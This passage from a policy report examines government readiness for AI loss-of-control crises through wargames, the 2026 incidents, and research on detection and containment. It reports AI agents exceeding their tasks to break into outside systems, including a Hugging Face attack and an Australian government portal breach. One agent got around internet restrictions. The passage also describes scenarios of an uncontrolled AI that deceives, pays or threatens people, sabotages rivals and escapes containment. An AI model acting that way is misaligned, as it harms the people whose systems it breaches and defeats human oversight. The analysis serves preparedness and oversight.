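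Players in both Two Moonshots and the economic games also wanted plans for working with AI companies, though for different reasons. The company in Two Moonshots was asking for help, while players in the economic games feared that AI companies might resist oversight. A single playbook could cover both cases if it established early what information a company must provide and when the government may intervene.

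The agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. The same organisation designed them all and told its notetakers to look for missing capabilities and playbooks, so it is not surprising that each game produced a list of them. The notetakers also recorded needs that were implied in discussion but never stated. The games gave players no budget, so they could ask for secure telephones, backup power and a team of AI analysts without deciding which to buy first, as a real official would have to.

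RAND has since grouped its games by theme. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 with European settings or players. The groups probably overlap, since Business and Civil Society games count towards both the loss-of-control set and an economic one, so adding the totals would overstate how many separate games support a finding.

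### Exercises that governments ran or joined

Governments regularly rehearse for cyberattacks. While preparing its AI playbook in 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises on security incidents involving AI systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency simulated attacks on the energy sector in its 2024 Cyber Europe exercise. Every year, a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia runs Locked Shields, in which national teams defend an invented country's networks against live attacks. Britain also tested its response to a pandemic in Exercise Pegasus. None of these published scenarios was about a superintelligence, but governments also hold exercises they never describe in public, and one of those could have been.

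Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France are the closest a government agency has come to the "Day After" games. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download and run.

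The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They had no independent way to judge the model's dangers and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They were also reluctant to act against a company their own government had funded, since that meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Once anyone could download the second model, pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

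People were behind all the attacks, so the exercises did not test a response to superintelligence. But the officials would face several of the same obstacles if a domestic company built a superintelligence. Their hesitation over a national champion is especially useful evidence, because a think-tank analyst playing a minister might not have felt it as strongly. The European Commission's enforcement powers, in force since August 2026, should let officials rely less on a developer's own account of its model.

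Members of two US House committees took part in an exercise on 21 July 2026, just over a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set the exercise in summer 2027, during a crisis over Taiwan. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the lawmakers played the United States, while an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played China. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo.

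The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the lawmakers changed their defences, it moved to logistics software they had left exposed. The tokens forced the lawmakers to choose, which RAND's players did not have to do, and the agent could adapt to their choices. The scenario was still a war between states, with AI among the weapons and targets. Defense One (2026) quoted Representative Michael McCaul on the destruction that Anthropic's Mythos model could cause "in the wrong hands", so he too was thinking of human attackers.

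### Canada's workshop on superintelligence

The clearest public example of officials discussing a superintelligence is a full-day workshop held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures the participants considered, all set in 2030.

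In the mildest future, AI has hardly improved. In another, it falls short of AGI, but society depends on it so much that people gradually lose their place in important decisions. Two others involve superintelligences that people can control. If several companies or states have one, the main danger is a catastrophic war. If only one does, whoever controls it may be able to dominate everybody else permanently.

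In the fifth future, nobody can control the superintelligence. At first it needs people, so it pays, threatens or persuades them to act for it. It may pretend to share their goals and help them develop new medicines, while quietly sabotaging any rival system. Once it can build and run its own machines, it no longer needs them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it will most likely be too late to stop such a system once it can outthink humanity, and they strongly prefer preventing it from being built.

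They still propose a last resort for the early stage. Governments would need a way to detect the system and a joint emergency plan, which might involve isolating or destroying the data centre where it was running. If it had already escaped, they might have to shut down the internet and any computers it could have reached. Countries would then need paper or other offline ways to keep essential services running, perhaps for a long time. The players in Robot Insurgency would have found this very hard, since they doubted that the United States could switch off even selected machines.

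The proposals include no-regret measures, such as better monitoring of AI incidents, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one possible future. One bet is an agreement that could halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. Governments would normally carry out the no-regret measures and only draft plans for the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may have to start on both now, because a breakthrough could leave no time and the burden of acting is modest compared with the danger. Their argument is persuasive for offline backups and emergency contacts, but less so for a worldwide halt, which would need inspections and could delay valuable uses of AI.

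The workshop named the scenario, the first of the five questions, but did not settle who would lead Canada's response or what legal powers they would use. Participants explored possible futures, whereas RAND's played officials working through a crisis hour by hour. The published recommendations are not government policy. The two CIGI researchers wrote them and note that participants and their organisations may disagree. Still, the Privy Council Office's role shows that, well before the incidents of 2026, people near the centre of a government considered the subject worth a day of intelligence officials' time.

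### How far to trust a game

A game can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, or that a plan depends on equipment that does not exist. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, an influenza pandemic exercise. Participants were unsure which federal agency would lead and how they would get enough supplies. Similar confusion appeared when a pandemic arrived the next year, though the exercise could not have shown that one was coming. Robot Insurgency may be useful in the same way. If experienced officials cannot say how they would disconnect a power company from an infected network, that is a problem no matter how likely the attack is.

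The games don't measure how likely such a crisis is, because their designers decide in advance that it happens. They are also weak evidence of what a president would decide. CNAS, a Washington think tank, told Congress that such exercises are "indicative" rather than predictive, and that anyone using the results should test them with more exercises and other analysis. It called its own findings from a single war game preliminary. RAND improved on that by running Robot Insurgency four times, but four runs with such different groups are still few.

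Players may be bolder than real officials because nobody dies if they are wrong, which could partly explain their willingness to sabotage LING MAO. Real officials would also have classified intelligence, perhaps including plans the players had never seen, and they could call the company that built the system. But they might be exhausted, distrust one another or receive contradictory reports. It is hard to know whether these differences would make the real response better or worse.

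The games also skip some of the hardest parts of a crisis. When Robot Insurgency begins, the attack is already obvious and the right people have assembled, so the players never have to wait for a company's report or settle which agency leads. After a week, the players receive a reliable answer about who attacked them, which an actual government might never get.

No game designer can write moves for an opponent far cleverer than any person, a problem peculiar to superintelligence. The agents in Robot Insurgency follow a script, so they cannot discover the players' plan and defeat it. CSIS's adaptive agent is a better opponent, but it learned from past human operations. A group that contained the threat in a game might therefore have learned only how to contain something much weaker than a superintelligence.

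The choice of players introduces another bias. For Robot Insurgency, RAND looked first for officials whose offices had dealt with AI policy, then for people in other national security agencies that AGI might affect. It added others who had shown an interest in AI or whom colleagues and invitees recommended. The players brought useful knowledge, and some were not technical experts. But officials who consider AGI a fantasy were probably less likely to be invited or to accept, although they might well be involved in a real crisis.

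Some of the money for these exercises comes from people who already worry about advanced AI. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency games with its own income and with gifts from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI's dangers, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. It used its own resources for the economic and Societal Warfare studies. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no sign that anyone altered the results. Funding is more likely to affect which crises people choose to play, since a donor who expected AI to progress slowly would have had less reason to pay for a game about rogue agents.

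Some of these weaknesses can be fixed. Smith and colleagues suggest letting future players identify the attacker quickly, or starting the scenario with the country's infrastructure already protected. Comparing those games with the original four would show whether the capabilities that players asked for improve their decisions. The researchers also propose asking players to criticise a finished playbook, which would first have to be written.

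## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents belonging to several companies broke into outside computer systems, which gave governments an unplanned test. No government appears to have announced activating a crisis plan. Officials mostly learned of the incidents from the companies, then held hearings, opened inquiries and proposed rules. The harm was small and the systems were far from superintelligent, so no government had to stop one itself. But officials still had to find out what had happened, tell the right colleagues and decide who was in charge, as they would in any larger emergency.

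### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, knowing that AI agents were involved but not whose they were. OpenAI established on 20 July that the agents were its own and announced this the next day. For four days, an American official reading Hugging Face's announcement would have faced a small version of the problem in RAND's Robot Insurgency game.

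OpenAI reported on 26 August that an internal team had noticed by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, that models under test had reached the open internet (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). The company conceded that some of the early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. No federal law clearly required it to tell the government in May, so officials had little chance to act on this early warning.

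After the attack, OpenAI communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An unnamed source told the paper that the company had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach. The 2016 cyber directive would make the FBI responsible for the investigation. Combs (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the bureau had declined to comment. The FBI may well have investigated, but no federal agency appears to have published an account of its actions or said that it led the response. The detailed public accounts came from OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood.

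When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with proprietary AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests, so the company used a Chinese model instead. The safeguards are meant to stop criminals, but a request to examine an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. A government could avoid this problem at little expense by arranging in advance for approved emergency teams to use the best models without those restrictions. If it waited until a crisis, the teams might lose a day asking for permission.

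### Ninety-two days in Australia

Australia's official response is the best documented. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the events of September. The breach took place on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia.

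| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a portal for Medicare statistics |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
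| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and rate its impact as "low"; they tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency, and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs Gallagher's advisers, and she asks for an urgent meeting |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |

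The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took roughly 54 days to notice it and another 29 to send its email. The government then took nine days to pass the news on, so faster officials could have shortened the delay by at most about a tenth.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He accepted that it should have shared partial information sooner. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That meeting might have been another chance to share information, but Altman may not have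 known about the breach then. If he didn't, personal contact between leaders is a poor substitute for a reporting rule, because company leaders can only pass on what their staff have told them.

The government's nine days reveal more about its preparations. Services Australia has a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and it went unread for more than 35 hours. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that AI had cut the usual time between finding a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. At that speed, an attacker who found the same flaw when OpenAI sent its email could have exploited it long before anyone at the agency opened the message. Staff moved quickly once they had confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They told the intelligence agency that afternoon, and the portal was down by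 6 pm.

### Why the coordinator heard so late

Australia already had a plan that could have covered the breach. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* cites the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, the country's general arrangements for emergencies, in connection with AI-related incidents. The obvious person to lead the response was the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness. The Cyber Security Act 2024 provides for the coordinator to oversee the whole government's response to significant cyber incidents, as the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) explains. Yet McGuinness was among the last senior officials to find out about the breach.

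The "low" rating probably explains much of the delay. It fairly described the damage. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or kept its access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor. But the incident mattered because an AI system given a routine research task had broken into a government computer, and the rating did not reflect that. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* calls it the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Like the EU's definition of a serious incident, a scale that measures only damage leaves out a loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone.

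Concern about publicity seems to have done more than any formal trigger to escalate the case. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six incidents in other countries, and asked whether it would announce the Australian one too. The next day a colleague asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, since "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on checking and repairing the flaw. That is the right order for an ordinary software flaw, but if the model itself were dangerous, the institute's specialists would be among the first people to call, because they might be able to judge what the model could do next.

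McDonald also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. By then the portal had been offline for three days, which weakened the usual reason for secrecy, that attackers might learn of a flaw before it is repaired. While the breach was undisclosed, other agencies had less reason to check their own systems. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites in Australia.

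The police had no part in the early response. They told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The police might also fail to investigate a runaway system if they waited for a complaint and the agency that found it saw a technical fault rather than a crime.

In 2024 the national audit office, ANAO, examined how Services Australia managed cyber incidents, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations. Across the federal government, 82% of the bodies that assessed themselves reported having an incident response plan. The weak point in September 2026 was the connection between one agency's plan and the national plan.

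### Who can see an agent misbehave

Kwon agreed at the October hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was searching some 50 petabytes of records for incidents of this kind, using its own models and about 7,000 dedicated chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. The records go back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

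A government could fund that search, but only the company has the records. An agency can watch for intrusions into its own computers, where an AI agent may look like any other visitor. The developer can see what task it gave the agent and what the agent did before and after the intrusion. So a government that wants early warning needs either reporting rules that companies follow or its own staff inside the companies. Hiring more cybersecurity staff at the agencies would only help them watch their own computers.

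Over the summer, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get into the US Education Department's civil rights website, and another used login details it had found online to collect public data from the Census Bureau. Agents also shared public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum. The New York Times reported the incidents on 25 September, drawing on research by the AI security firm Transluce. OpenAI had told the agencies about the incidents "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, and it maintained that none of them was a breach.

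The agencies responded calmly. The SEC said it was not aware of any access to private information, the Commerce Department noted that the census data was public, and the Education Department said it had found no sign of an effect on its systems. None claimed to have noticed the agents before OpenAI notified them. Automatic defences may have blocked the attempt on the education site, as they block many attacks on large websites, in which case nobody needed to know that the visitor was an AI to stop it. But officials who treat each attempt as routine will not notice when one company's agents are behind several of them. Former officials had warned in August that government systems could face such intrusions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

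Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, and it reported a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google reported that their agents had attempted break-ins. No government appears to have made a separate public response to any of these disclosures. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. He promised to notify the authorities of any misaligned activity within days.

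Britain's AI Security Institute is the main example of a government body that observed such behaviour itself. It tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's unreleased flagship, in a simulated network with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. This is the kind of early warning the Australians lacked, but the institute did not publish the result until 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. It may have warned ministers privately before then.

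### Inquiries, pauses and new rules

In the United States, the most visible response came from investigators and legislators. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack did not prompt it. Both inquiries could establish what the companies knew and when, and the threat of punishment may make companies more careful. But they cannot contain an ongoing incident, and a company that expects a lawsuit may become slower to volunteer bad news.

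The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force came 11 to 12 weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. More hearings are likely in 2027. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). But the report that prompted her remarks was about people misusing chatbots to plan attacks, not agents acting on their own.

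Companies, not governments, stopped the work that had caused the incidents. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September, it paused most work in which its most capable models could use outside tools, after another agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI could impose these pauses much faster than a regulator could have, but it could also end them whenever it chose. The European Commission's enforcement powers did not take effect until three weeks after the attack.

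Australia's response went furthest. Prime Minister Albanese revealed the breach on 23 September and told OpenAI's Sam Altman of the country's "extreme concern" (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). Within a week, the government had ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, 2026, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*). It also commissioned a "rapid review" from the prime minister's department, the coordinator, the intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia itself. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* describes the subject as the government's arrangements for "an AI-driven cyber incident". The rapid review is therefore the closest thing to an official after-action review of how a government handled a rogue AI agent.

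The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the review's findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The public knows what the reviewers want to change but not what they think went wrong. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders cannot check this. His claim is also hard to reconcile with the nine days, although he may have meant the agencies' technical work. Publishing the full text would also be useful because the reviewers included several of the bodies whose performance was in question.

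Under Australia's plans, a new regulator could fine companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Ministers are also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties, which should reduce the incentive to hide incidents.

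The recommendation on reporting is only that the Australian government "consider" a mandatory duty to report incidents within a set time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has not said how long companies would have, and it does not expect to introduce the legislation until 2027. Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, asked where the skilled people to do the testing would come from. The Pentagon's empty posts suggest that such people may be hard to find.

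### What the incidents put to the test

Detection appears to have been the weakest part of governments' response. In the incidents that became public, the victim, the developer or an outside research group noticed first, and apparently never a government. Intelligence agencies may have seen more than they disclosed, but the Australian government's internal emails, written before anyone expected to publish them, contain no hint that any agency knew about the Medicare breach before 10 September.

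Officials would not necessarily be as slow in a graver crisis. An agency that found hospitals shutting down would not rate the impact as low or wait for a regular meeting to brief the minister. In October, Australian officials took down several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. This is decent evidence that they can act fast when they recognise the danger. But a system able to plan ahead might avoid doing anything conspicuous until it had spread. In that case, the slow handling of a quiet breach would be the better guide to what would happen.

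The incidents are much weaker evidence about the later stages of a crisis. OpenAI could stop its agents because it still controlled the computers they ran on, so no president had to look for a usable emergency power and no official had to persuade a foreign cloud company to shut the agents down. No government had to convince another that an intrusion was an accident, either. Australia came closest to these situations when its intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's local team on 16 September, then helped to arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco for 22 September.

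## How policy researchers have assessed preparedness

Researchers had described several of these weaknesses before the incidents of 2026 exposed them. Most assessments since 2024 conclude that governments are poorly prepared for a loss of control over an advanced AI system. The researchers relied mainly on public documents and hypothetical scenarios, so they could not have found a secret plan. Some experts want governments to write plans for particular AI crises, while others think a sudden superintelligence is unlikely and would rather make society more resilient to shocks of all kinds.

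### Three emergencies for the federal government

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined three emergencies and asked how the US government would detect each one and how it could respond. In the first, a company loses control of a system that is speeding up its own AI research. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes a model that can help people make biological weapons, and users soon find a way around its safeguards.

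The loss-of-control scenario comes close to a sudden superintelligence. In it, an AI company's previous model made its research two or three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest the new model may soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's computers. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Within a few days to a few months, the system is far more intelligent than the best human scientists, and earlier versions of it have designed most of the controls meant to restrain it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to call.

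Wasil's team found gaps at every stage of the government's response. Rules at the time required companies to report safety test results, but not dangerous abilities that staff noticed during other work. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why an AI system's skill at AI research was a security threat. Australia's slow handling of the Medicare breach later supported the concern that warnings might not reach senior officials.

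If a warning did reach the top of government, the researchers wanted officials to stop the system's development, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. Stopping development would be the hardest step because the president has no clear emergency power to order it. The researchers also noted that FEMA's National Preparedness Report did not include AI among its risks. RAND's federal risk assessment partly filled that gap three months later with a chapter on AI.

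The paper made ten recommendations. The table compares them with what the federal government has made public since.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Public position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff | No public programme |
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | None announced; the Super Intelligence Force is building a warning system for laboratories |
| Government auditors inside AI companies | The White House accord promises outside auditors, whom the companies choose |
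| An office for AI emergencies | The Super Intelligence Force, which a later president could abolish |
| More expertise and awareness of threats | A reserve of outside experts, ordered in June 2026 |
| Response plans with clear triggers | None public |
| Regular drills | Two CISA exercises in 2024 on AI security incidents; none public on loss of control |
| Protection for model weights | Partnerships with willing companies, and guidance from the NSA |
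| A clear division of responsibilities | The NSA director designates powerful models; nobody has a published duty to lead if one escapes |
| Coordination with other countries | A channel with China, with few public details |

The government has done the most work on protecting models and the least on deciding what to do if that protection fails. Trump also revoked the 2023 reporting rules, some of which California's SB 53 has replaced. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which would help the alarmed staff in the scenario.

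Wasil and colleagues chose the scenarios and imagined how officials would react, and their method did not include checking those reactions with officials. The scenarios also rest on five assumptions, including that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control an AI agent's goals. The researchers call these assumptions plausible but do not estimate their likelihood. Plausibility is enough to justify writing a short plan, but officials would want some idea of the odds before paying for resident inspectors at every leading company.

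### Planning for a loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 RAND paper by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, focused on emergencies in which nobody controls the AI system. It found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also lacked a shared definition of loss of control and did not agree on its best warning signs. They relied heavily on developers' own tests to detect it, although a model may behave differently during a test. Containment might fail if the system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

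The team wanted governments to agree on a definition and consider requiring companies to report incidents. It also wanted developers to practise their escalation procedures and prepare containment measures they could use quickly.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" now appears in California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. But the threshold for what counts still varies. California's clause requires death or injury, while the EU's code would also cover an escape that hurt nobody.

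The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including deception, manipulation of human operators and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing obedient. These could help officials decide when to act, but Somani and colleagues report that researchers have already found signs of deception and self-preservation in advanced models. If every such sign triggered an emergency response, officials would soon ignore the warnings. A better trigger would probably require both bad behaviour and the ability to do damage, such as deception by a model that can also break out of its developer's network.

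In October 2025, RAND published an outline by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues for a response plan. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and focus on the institutions and rules a government would need first. No government appears to have published a plan based on the outline.

Gruetzemacher's own framework for the response separates accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise, from cases in which an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because the trouble should end once the connections are cut. A hostile AI would adapt, so he proposes a series of increasingly severe measures that leaders would have to authorise, from isolating particular systems to shutting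 down critical infrastructure. People would then have to remove the threat before restoring anything, because dormant copies might start up again.

This distinction is useful, but officials might not know in the first hours which kind of incident they faced. The framework deliberately leaves out detection and verification, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that governments are weakest at detection. Gruetzemacher hopes that a response could still work even if detection is poor. That seems optimistic for the severe measures, since few leaders would shut down a power grid based on a doubtful report.

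RAND's Michael Vermeer studied the last-resort technical options for stopping a rogue AI that had escaped containment and spread around the world. He concluded in November 2025 that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* reports that the options he considered also carry a significant risk of collateral damage. Vermeer describes his analysis as preliminary. He recommends that countries coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would take great risks and probably fail.

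The RAND publications agree partly because they share authors. Vermeer also co-wrote the October outline, and he and Boudreaux both worked on that month's report by Smith and colleagues about the Robot Insurgency games. The publications' conclusion that the United States lacks a plan may well be right, but it is closer to one group's considered opinion than to three separate findings.

### Two reviews of Washington's planning

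On 18 September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. Afterwards, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) concluded that the US government had "yet to develop robust contingency plans" for future systems that cause systemic risks. By this wording, the government could still have weaker plans. The report presents the conclusion as a general judgement and does not list the plans its writers examined.

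The Federation suggests a coordination hub based partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies. The hub would collect reports of AI threats, help agencies plan, and organise exercises, but it would not direct AI development. This would make it easier to assemble the facts about an escaped model, though someone else would still need authority to stop it. The Federation also wants officials to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating much of AI research, so that they could act without first agreeing on what AGI means.

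The report acknowledges that some people find AGI too vague or distant to deserve much attention from policymakers now. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, funded the report, co-hosted the meeting and supplied one of the background papers. The Federation says the views are its own, but the partnership probably influenced the choice of subject and speakers.

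In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), CNAS supports rapid AI development but fears that a disaster could turn the public against the technology, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. The paper calls current preparations "insufficient" and describes the AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint. CNAS's support for rapid development makes this criticism harder to dismiss as the view of people who want to slow AI down.

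CNAS recommends contingency plans that would let officials act faster, regular exercises with companies, and a formal way to learn from each incident. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to lead on AI risks across the government. But in June 2026, the president gave part of that work to the NSA. No federal agency appears to have published a review of its response to the Hugging Face attack.

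### Rating capabilities across many scenarios

A plan made for one scenario may work badly in another, as Britain's influenza planning showed. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking which capabilities would help in many different AI crises, so that nobody has to predict which one will happen. They did the study in the summer of 2026 for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce.

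The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, the team chose three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations per class and 32 in all. For loss of control, the questions were whether the system was in a few hands or widely spread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement had taken place. The team then looked for published scenarios that fit the combinations, chose the more severe when more than one fit, and ended up with 28 scenarios.

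The researchers then listed 65 capabilities. For every capability in every scenario, a rater applies three yes-or-no tests, called "gates", and two three-point scales.

| Criterion | What the rater asks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
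| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm would its use cause? | 1 low, 2 significant, 3 severe |

If a capability is not applicable, the rater leaves the other answers blank. Otherwise the rater writes down reasons before giving scores, and must choose when in the story the government would act. At that point the need must exist, a well-meaning government would have to know about it and agree to act, and the action must still be able to reach its target. If a model escapes on Friday and its developer discovers the escape on Saturday, the rater would score a shutdown as of Saturday. This rule prevents raters from assuming the government knew things it would not have known.

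The completed ratings can answer different questions. The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would help without doing severe harm:

No-regret count = number of scenarios where A is yes, E is at least 2, and X is at most 2.

The ratings in this small example are invented. A tick marks each scenario that passes the rule.

| Capability | Escaped model on rented servers | AI-designed virus | Criminals attack a power grid with AI | Official uses AI to seize power | Count |
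|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies and companies together | E2, X1 ✓ | E2, X1 ✓ | E2, X1 ✓ | E1, X1 | 3 |
| Suspend the cloud accounts running a model | E3, X2 ✓ | Not applicable | E2, X2 ✓ | E1, X2 | 2 |
| Cut the country off from the internet | E3, X3 | Not applicable | E2, X3 | E1, X3 | 0 |

Coordination ranks first because it helps a little in most crises, although it fails when the official seizing power also runs the agencies. Cutting off the internet scores zero because it does severe harm, despite its effect on the escaped model. A government that cared only about decisive measures could require E to be 3 instead of at least 2. Coordination's count would then fall to zero, and suspending cloud accounts would rank first with a count of one.

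The count does not fully support the term "no-regret." The lowest level of externalities covers any purely financial cost, so a capability that would cost billions can score as well as a list of telephone numbers. The library also consists of crises, so a high count cannot show that a preparation would be worth its price if advanced AI never caused a crisis. Officials would still have to weigh the results against their budget and other needs.

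### What the pilot found

Of the 13 capabilities the team had time to rate, 12 generally had to be prepared in advance. Coordination within government and joint action with other countries ranked highest under most rules. But when the team counted only decisive measures, coordination within government passed in 4% of scenarios (about one), while containing a deployed model passed in 32% (about nine).

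Loss of control appeared to be the hardest threat to improvise a response to. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government needed the capability but could not assemble it in time. The figure was 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If the raters are right, a government with 11 of the 12 would be little better off than one with none. A government with an independent 90% chance of having each capability ready would have all 12 only about 28% of the time. This is probably too pessimistic, since people in a crisis improvise substitutes that a rater would not think of beforehand, but it shows why a few well-funded agencies may not be enough.

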